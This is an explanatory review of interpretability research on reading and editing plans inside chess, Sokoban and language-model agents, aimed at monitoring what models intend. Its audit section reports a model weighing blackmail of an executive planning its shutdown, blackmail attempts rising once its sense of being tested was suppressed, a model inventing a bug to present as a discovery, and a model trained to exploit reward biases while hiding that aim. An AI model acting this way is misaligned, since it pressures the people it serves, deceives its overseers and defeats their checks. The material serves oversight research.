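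Sandmann and colleagues tested for look-ahead in forgotten puzzles by repeating the experiments of Jenner and colleagues. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this test, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could use. A probe recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, but the researchers had to give it the landing square of the correct first move.

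These results show that look-ahead contributes to the small probability the winning move has at the end, but not that it made the move rank first in an earlier layer. To test that, the researchers cut the look-ahead weight in layer 12 and a similar one in layer 13, then read the network's prediction at layer 13. The winning move had ranked first there in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, and the cut removed it from first place in 32.2% of them. Cutting the strongest other weight in each of the two heads instead did so in 8.4%.

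So look-ahead through these two connections was necessary in at least roughly 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the 8,648, though some of those would have changed under any cut. The figure is a minimum because the information can also travel by other routes. The test gives no evidence about the other 56% of forgotten puzzles, where the winning move led at some earlier layer but not at layer 13. The replication therefore rules out luck as a general explanation, but it doesn't show how many individual hits were real solutions.

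The 71.7% figure makes the steering results look more decisive than they are. On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. At these rates, about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering must therefore do more than uncover answers the network already had. A more aggressive network may be better at puzzles in general, and it may solve the forgotten ones more often because they were already closest to being solved.

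An experiment that steered the network at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override. Steering toward exposing the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the readings at the middle layers barely changed, and about three quarters of the winning move's gain in log odds came from the last layer. Steering seems to have weakened whatever the last layer does to reject the move. If it had instead helped the network find a better solution, the gain should have appeared in earlier layers.

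### A leading move can still be a rejected candidate

The last layer does more than introduce errors. The full network fails on every forgotten puzzle, so an earlier layer will look better on those puzzles. On the 23,601 puzzles in a matching collection that the full network solves, layer 13 ranks the winning move first only 76.7% of the time.

Middle layers also rank highly some bad moves that the full network does not choose. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, layer 12 gave 51.7% to a losing rook move and 28.0% to the sacrifice. The full network gave them 0.2% and 87.5%. An observer at layer 12 would have been wrong about the network's choice both here and in the queen puzzle, where the layer's top move was the winning one.

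The action that leads at a middle layer may not be the one the agent takes, so a monitor can't treat a safe action there as assurance or a harmful one as the agent's final choice. Like rare changes of plan, situations where late layers tend to change the leading action need their own calibration. For Leela, those situations are sacrifices. Researchers studying a Sokoban agent went beyond decoding its plan and changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour followed.

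It also matters whether the monitor is meant to read the decision of the network alone or of the complete program. In normal play, Leela's search uses the policy head's probabilities only as a guide to which moves to examine, so even the last layer's top-ranked move is only a candidate. The complete program played the winning first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when its search was limited to 8 positions, and in 99.1% when the limit was 2,048.

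## A Sokoban agent whose plan can be read and redirected

The chess readout covers one move at a time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read an entire route from the network activations of an agent playing the box-pushing game Sokoban, then rewrote the route to see whether the agent would go a different way. The agent has no built-in planner.

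### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent has to push every box onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable, and the agent benefits from planning routes in advance.

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for boxes on targets and a small penalty for each step. They gave it neither a model of the game's rules nor a search procedure. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind used in training.

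The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. An intermediate state can therefore come from an early layer or an early tick, and layer 3 at the first tick comes before layer 1 at the second. The board doesn't change between the ticks of one move, so a change of plan between those ticks or between layers can't be a response to new information.

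Each layer's state keeps the layout of the board, with 32 numbers for every square, so researchers can examine what the network represents about a particular square.

### A map of arrows

Before training any probes, Bush and colleagues had to guess what a planner would need to represent. They chose two concepts, each defined for a single square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so
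- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next box will go

Each concept can take five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's labels from its 32 numbers.

The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score. For each value, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right, and recall R is the share of squares with that value that the probe finds:

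F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The macro F1 is the plain average over the five values, which gives the rare directions as much weight as "never".

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board (baseline) | 0.23 | 0.25 |

This baseline is easy to beat because it uses only the contents of a single square. When the researchers gave the probes a 3×3 patch, the baseline rose to 0.46 for steps and 0.52 for pushes, still far below the scores from the network's state. A linear probe with 160 weights can't solve Sokoban, so the network must have done most of the computation behind the probe's predictions.

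Drawing each prediction as an arrow on its square produces a map where the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The maps often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, and more of these mistakes are in the agent's own steps than in the boxes' routes.

The map shows where things will go but not when. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming actions. They used probes that read a layer's entire state to predict the action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the square-level ones but only slightly outperformed a baseline that used the raw board.

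The probes may also decode a route that the agent has not decided to follow. When the researchers removed the agent from the board, the probes still decoded routes linking boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the routes later disappeared.

### A route that fails

In one hand-built level, the shortest route from the upper-left box to the central target goes down into a corridor. After the first tick, the decoded plan follows this route, which can't work because the box would block the corridor. The agent couldn't get to the box's left side to push it onward, or reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shift from the corridor to a longer route that avoids it.

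Bush and colleagues take such cases as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The arrows show that the plan changed, but not why. The researchers also chose the examples without reporting how often such changes occur.

They also added and removed walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan switched in only three of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

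### More time to think

The researchers next made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks on an unchanging board. The macro F1 of the decoded plan rose over these ticks at all three layers. The score compares the plan with what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the plan was settling, but not necessarily that it was improving.

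Levels with a trap give better evidence of improvement. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14.

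The decoded plans suggest that the agent used the time to correct its plan. In the longest corridors, the plan at first includes the losing push. While the agent stands still, a path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the near box out of the way. This takes more ticks in longer corridors.

### Writing in a different route

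To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has one weight vector w for each value of a concept, and adding that vector to a square's state g should make the network represent the square as having that value:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives success rates in percent.

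| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, control | Box's route | Box's route, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of random vectors. Part of the effect may therefore come simply from disturbing the short route. But the trained vectors did much better in every case, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour in the examples shown.

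This is stronger evidence than changing only the next output would be, because the agent followed the new route and finished the level. But the researchers rewrote "never" onto the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit would last. When they wrote only arrows, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. On 200 further levels with a corridor trap, it solved none without extra thinking time. Adding a step it had failed to plan, such as entering the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

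### The most readable layer and the best one to edit

In the main agent, probes read box pushes best at layer 2, but editing them worked best at layer 3. The mismatch is larger in two other Sokoban agents that Bush and colleagues trained. In one, a DRC with nine layers and a single tick per move, probes could read box plans at layers 6 to 8, slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the box's route succeeded far more often at layer 6.

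The other was a ResNet, a network of 24 blocks with no memory between moves. Its probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10 and then got worse, while its probes for the agent's steps improved until about layer 16 before getting worse. Edits at layer 1 still worked very well in both types of level. At later layers, the agent's path was easier to change than the box's route.

A probe can read any clear copy of the plan, but an edit has to change a copy that the network will still use, early enough for the rest of the plan to adjust. For example, layer 6 might choose a box's route, which layers 7 and 8 then copy to work out the agent's steps. The copy at layer 8 might be the easiest to read, but changing it would not change the choice at layer 6. Bush and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind for the nine-layer agent. For the ResNet, they suggest that the first layer forms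 a rough plan that later layers refine, so an early edit affects all the later refinements.

These explanations are still hypotheses. In both networks, the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four for the edits to work, and an edit of a given size may disturb one layer more than another.

The best layer for an edit also depends on what the edit changes. In the corridor levels, writing the agent's entry into the corridor worked well at layer 2 of the main agent, while writing a new direction for the near box did no better there than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Choosing a monitor's layer by probe accuracy may therefore select one where the plan can be read but no longer changed.

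### The circuit behind the arrows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a separately trained DRC with the same three layers and three ticks, and found that its plan can be read without a probe. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each with one number per square, and many of them stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers count 59 of these "path channels" among the network's 96 channels.

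Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead, so the network stores some information about timing.

The weights between these channels show how the plan develops. The network first marks squares next to boxes and targets. Small filters then extend these marks square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, favouring straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative values, and the same filters pass these back along the route, which erases it. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

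Taufeeque and colleagues traced a revision through this circuit on a 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from a target reached a fork, continued straight up, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from there and weakened the route at the fork, which allowed the other branch to grow until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the route remained and the decoded plan ran through the wall. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels, and making the negative values positive stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones.

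This identifies a cause for the revision, which the changing arrows alone could not do. The researchers also tested how the network chooses between two routes. They started it with two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one. In this level, the network favoured the route that was closer to completion, so its usual preference for short routes seems to arise because they connect sooner.

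The researchers argue that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tested how often an edit made the agent take a chosen alternative action. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases and editing along probe directions in 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These results support their criticism much more for agent movements than for box movements.

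Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different starting values. But 21 of the original network's channels remain hard to interpret, and a small change to an obstacle sometimes alters the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Finding only the plans one looks for

Bush and colleagues found a plan made of arrows because they had chosen to probe for one. If the network had planned in some other form, their probes might have failed, and that failure would have ruled out only the two concepts they probed for. The form of a plan is also unusually easy to guess in Sokoban because the network's state has the same layout as the board, while a language-model agent that edits files has no such grid.

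The path channels are a partial answer to this objection, because Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and still found directions of movement. But they already knew the earlier probe results, so their search wasn't independent.

Du and Chung (2026) came closer to an independent test in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. They did not give the teams the published findings or web access. Their system, Station, recovered 75.8% of the findings on average and generally probed for concepts similar to the published ones, but it missed that the network plans from both ends. Four other set-ups recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, and their records suggest that unsuitable early choices of what to probe for held back the later work. The 2025 paper may have been in the underlying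 language models' training data, so Station's success is weak evidence that the concepts are easy to find.

An earlier proposal avoids choosing concepts by using the network's own format. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the board from the network's first encoding of it, then applies the decoder to later layers, much as the logit lens applies the final readout to earlier layers. If the network represented future positions in the same format as the current one, the decoder would output them as boards. The method worked on a small network that predicted how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, but found no consistent sign of planning in a chess network.

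The method still assumes that a plan is a series of complete positions. The Sokoban agent stores directions on squares, so a decoder that returns boards would probably miss its plan. Probes on individual squares would also miss a plan stored as future boards. A negative result from either method is therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't planning.

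## Words planned ahead and the Jacobian lens

A language model's plans might consist of words it will write later. The logit lens and the tuned lens are poorly suited to finding these words because both predict the next token. Suppose a model finishing a couplet settles on the rhyme "rabbit" at the line break, then starts the line with "His". An accurate next-token readout at the line break would show "His", even if the model's internal state there also encoded "rabbit".

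Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documented a case like this in 2025. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes how they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined the model's features. A feature is a direction in the activations that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, has identified, and it often matches a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "a powerful habit".

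### A test for planning a later word

Earlier probes for future tokens looked a fixed number of positions ahead, but a rhyme may be six tokens away in one line and nine in the next. Nainani and colleagues designed a test that works at any distance. Suppose the model is about to write token y_n, and the finished text contains a later token y_m. The test has three steps:

1. Find the circuit behind y_n. This is a small set of features, each at a particular layer and position, that restores at least 60% of the original prediction when the researchers set all other features to zero. It typically has 20,000 to 30,000 members.
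2. Keep the features that write toward y_m. Each feature adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream. It qualifies if y_m is among the highest-scoring tokens when the unembedding is applied to w alone.
3. Suppress those features by replacing the state h with h − αw, where α sets the strength, and let the model continue. The model counts as planning y_m if y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m disappears from the output.

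If suppressing a feature has an effect only immediately before y_m, the researchers call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if y_m already appears in the prompt or if the suppression produces nonsense.

They ran the test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so a good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it.

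The researchers then examined 60 short Python exercises that this model solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. The base version of Gemma, which has no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

One exercise was to sort pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting the token "1" was active before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing such features made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote "1" and failed the exercise. In another exercise, the base model had features for two competing tokens, "2" from the correct formula and "-" from a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but suppressing the "-" features led it to write the correct one.

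The second exercise also exposes a weakness in the test. It asks for the n-th tetrahedral number, and in the instruction-tuned model the earliest feature that passed the test for "2" was active on the word "find" in the instruction. The instruction doesn't mention tetrahedral numbers until after that word, and a transformer's state can't depend on later text, so the feature can't have reflected a plan for this formula. It may promote "2" for some other reason, and suppressing it may have disrupted the program. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing unrelated features of similar strength would help rule this out, but the definition of planning doesn't require that comparison.

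The test can also miss plans. Suppression has to change the next token, so a plan for "rabbit" that leaves the opening "His" unchanged would fail the test at the line break. The test also needs the finished text to know which later tokens to look for. A monitor doesn't have that text, although the researchers suggest it could look for features that write toward tokens absent from the input.

### Predicting properties of a whole response

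A plan might also cover the whole response instead of one word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted properties of the coming response, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would feature and the option a multiple-choice answer would end with. The researchers conclude that models plan these properties.

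Some of this information is in the request itself. For example, anyone who reads a request for a haiku can predict a short response. A probe's predictions could be evidence of planning only to the extent that they are better than those of a text-only baseline, as with the earlier probes for whether an agent will ask or act.

A probe that reads the state at the end of the prompt can't identify a choice the model makes while writing, even if the probe beats the baseline. If the model writes ten sampled responses to one prompt, that state is identical in all ten, so the probe makes the same prediction each time. It can estimate that the model tends to choose a cat for its story, but not that a particular story will be about a dog.

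### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is a method for finding words that the model's current state makes more likely anywhere in the rest of the output, not only as the next token.

Consider a small change δ to the state at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions as well. At a position t′, which may be t itself or any later one, the final layer's state changes by approximately

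Δh_(final,t′) ≈ [∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)] δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final state per unit of change in one coordinate of the middle state. On a single prompt, this matrix reflects both what a direction generally leads the model to say and how the model happens to be using it there. To isolate the general effect, the researchers average over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t:

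J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)]

The lens multiplies the state by this matrix and then applies the usual final steps:

JacobianLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) W_U

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, it has one matrix per layer and so can correct for representation drift, but it gets the matrix differently.

| Lens | Step before the final normalization | Source of the map | Meaning of a high-ranking word |
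|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | none needed | The state already encodes the word as the last layer would |
| Tuned | affine map | training to match the next-token prediction | The state predicts that the word comes next |
| Jacobian | multiplication by J_ℓ | average of measured derivatives | The state points in a direction that tends to make the word likelier, now or later |

The locked-file example shows why the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can disagree. Suppose a number x at layer 8 is 1 if the file is locked and 0 if not, and later layers add 4 to the score for "ask" whenever x is above 0.5. A tuned lens learns to raise "ask" when x is 1. But a tiny change to x, from either 0 or 1, doesn't change the score for "ask", so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens doesn't raise "ask". If a larger x also makes the model slightly more likely to mention the lock later, the Jacobian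 lens will show "locked", which describes what layer 8 contains better than "ask" does. However, the Jacobian lens can miss information that acts only through such thresholds.

The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a known, unstated intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and large on poetry. The tuned lens came last overall and almost never found the concept on poetry, where the readout position was a line break.

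The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is the task the tuned lens is trained for. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens on that task came almost entirely from its constant term, which is the same for every input. Its better score in those layers therefore comes from having learned which outputs are typical, not from extracting more information from the state.

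The details of how the Jacobian lens is computed matter little. The researchers got fairly similar results when they counted only effects on the present token, counted only effects on later tokens, or held attention patterns fixed. Averaging over ten passages was enough for the lens to outperform the other lenses.

### Three bands of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The paper numbers layers by percentage depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they often include concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token.

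In one test, Sonnet had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". The researchers read the model's state at the fragment "ook". Across successive layers, the top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven", and the final layers showed "edly", the rest of the word being copied. It would be wrong to read each change as a revision of the next token, because "nine" was never a candidate for the output.

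The noise in the early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts or that the lens can't read them. In an experiment without the lens, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is good evidence that the network settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input around that depth, though it doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

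### Replacing a planned word or strategy

The researchers swapped concepts to test whether the model uses what the lens shows. The lens associates each word with a vector at each layer. They measured how strongly the model's state contained the vectors of two words, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

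They applied the same method to a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line the lens showed "fight", and Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because it shows that a word the model had yet to write influenced the word before it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but here only the last two words did. The swap also covered every token position, so it doesn't show that the model had settled on the rhyme by the line break.

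In another experiment, the prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the last outcome as having made Sonnet either happy or sad. Sonnet then had to consider whether to repeat or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts named both strategies. Swapping these concepts between the two versions reversed the choice in both.

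This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the reading identifies the strategy before the letter appears, and changing the strategy changes the action. It shows that the model uses the strategy to pick the letter. But the example is small and the action follows almost immediately, so it doesn't show that a strategy chosen at the start of a long task would last.

### Unstated intentions in audits

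The same lens can show words related to misconduct even when a model's text contains none. The significance of such a reading depends on how the researchers checked it.

In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", and "leverage" and "threatening" still appeared just before it responded. Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so the words reflected an option available in the situation rather than a decision to take it.

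The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", as though the model had recognized the scenario as a test. To check whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 related words and word fragments in the middle band. The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognizing the test seems to have contributed to its good behaviour, although it still refused in most runs. But removing these directions also makes it harder for the model to write words like "scenario", and what it writes influences what it does next, so the experiment can't separate the effect of silently recognizing the test from the effect of writing about it.

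A case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to a change of plan. The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. "Fake" remained while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

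The researchers didn't intervene on these readings, and they already knew what the model had gone on to do. A reader who knows the outcome can easily find a word that fits, because there are many layers and positions, each with a long list of words. Using "fake" as an alarm would also require knowing how often it appears when a model keeps searching honestly.

Another case gives firmer evidence because it includes a comparison with a normal model. Researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in its training rewards, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. On all three kinds of prompt tested, the Jacobian lens placed "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's responses. The logit lens found neither word. The Jacobian lens also found neither in a model trained without the hidden aim, so the reading depends on the training.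 But the reading appeared even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", so it is a sign of a general disposition rather than a plan for the current response.

### What a list of single words leaves out

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The researchers built two extensions to address this. One, the template lens, has a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the model's state at that point. Unlike the original lens, the template lens worked about as well for multi-token concepts as for single-token ones. But it is based on what usually comes next, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the final answer too early.

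The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose whole phrases that together account for the state. On the executive's email, it returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases are much easier to interpret than separate words, but the method requires two additional trained models.

Even complete words don't show how concepts relate. An agent that intends to delete a backup after the tests pass and one that intends to keep the backup until then might both produce "delete", "backup" and "tests", although the difference is crucial for a monitor.

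The averaging also removes information about timing. A high-ranking word might come next, come forty tokens later or never appear. Because the passages were 128 tokens long, the average doesn't directly measure effects more than 127 tokens ahead. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it acts, the action is well outside that range when the reasoning begins. The lens may still show the action if the model stores distant and nearby plans in the same way, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

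Some behaviour may bypass these concepts. When the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet was working with a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked only to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that enough training might make a misaligned behaviour equally automatic, and the lens could then miss it.

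### Hidden sums in DeepSeek V3

For some hidden values, the simpler logit lens works as well. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3, a large open model, to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The model had to answer without written reasoning, but the prompt included a row of dots between the question and the answer. Filler like this improved its accuracy slightly on these sums and much more on some other tasks.

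The logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

To check that the model used the information in the dots, Brauer and colleagues chose a version of the task with only one fact to retrieve. They copied the stored attention data for 100 dots from one question into a second. This raised the first question's answer from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

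With a Jacobian lens made for DeepSeek V3, both numbers and their sum were clearest at the same layers and positions as with the logit lens, and accuracy was within two percentage points. This fits the results on Sonnet, where the Jacobian lens had only a modest lead on two-step factual questions. The comparison covers single-token numbers read where they are clearest, so the Jacobian lens may still do better in earlier layers or on more abstract concepts. But a researcher who knows which value to look for can try the logit lens first, since it requires no extra computation to set up.

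## Tool-using agents: the layer at which a tool call is decided

A tool call is easier to locate in the output than the effect of a planned rhyme, which can involve several words. An agent calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that saves files, by writing text in a fixed format, and other software then carries out the call. Qwen3 models open each call with a special single-token marker. If their written reasoning is switched off, the first token of the reply shows whether the model is calling a tool or answering in ordinary text. A layer readout for that token therefore covers the whole choice, as it does with the chess network.

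### One verb, two outcomes

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for the layer at which Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool. An agent has a long prompt containing role instructions, tool descriptions, a template for tool calls and the user's request. The researchers needed to change the model's decision while keeping almost everything else the same. In coding tasks, changing one verb was enough. With a file-writing tool available, the model called the tool when asked to "save" a function but answered in text when asked to "explore" it.

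They built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in this verb, keeping only pairs in which the verb changed the outcome. One prompt in each pair has an execution verb, such as "write" or "build", and the other has an analysis verb, such as "discuss" or "review". They used 300 pairs to develop the method and held out 200 for testing.

Whether the model calls a tool depends on how well the request fits the tool, not just on the verb. Requests to "review" code led to a call 4.0% of the time when the tool wrote files, but 100% of the time when it submitted reviews.

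Next, the researchers patched states from the execution prompt into the run on the paired analysis prompt, one layer and one position at a time. Patching worked at the verb's position in early layers and, in later layers, at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first output token. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position alone produced a call on every held-out analysis prompt, so by then that position holds enough information to determine the choice.

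### Adding and removing the tool-call vector

To summarize the difference between the two kinds of prompt, Gong and colleagues averaged it over the 300 development pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σ_i [h_24(execution prompt i) − h_24(analysis prompt i)]

Here h_24 is the residual stream at the last prompt position as it enters layer 24, and μ is the resulting tool-call vector. Adding μ to the state on held-out analysis prompts raised the share that led to a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on execution prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%. Adding μ also raised the marker's average score from 25.1 to 32.5, about the same as the marker's normal score on execution prompts.

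These prompts resemble the ones that produced the vector, and the researchers had selected them for a clear contrast. In harder tests, the same direction, with its length adjusted to each setting, gave complete control over calls for web searches, database queries and emails. The original vector also suppressed 93.1% of calls in response to requests without an explicit instruction, such as questions that begin "Is it true that".

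Control was weaker in long conversations from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The prompts there had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% and 0%. The researchers repeated the test on six other models, each with its own vector:

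| Model | Calls suppressed | Text replies turned into calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

The vectors for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral came from τ²-Bench conversations rather than coding tasks, so the results for these two models are weaker evidence of transfer. All these figures concern only the marker that opens a call. The researchers didn't check whether the model then chose a suitable tool or completed the task.

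### A default to call

It would be natural to assume that execution verbs trigger a call. The evidence suggests instead that the prompt makes calling the default and analysis verbs suppress it. With neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider", Qwen3-8B already gave the marker an average probability of 0.85. Removing parts of the prompt shows where this default comes from:

| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Probability of a call, neutral verb | Probability of a call, analysis verb |
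|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template makes calling a tool the default, and the tool description makes the model more sensitive to the request. The last row is less informative than it looks, because a model that hasn't seen the template may attempt a call in some other format. The default also requires a task, since greetings and unrelated questions didn't lead to calls even with the full prompt.

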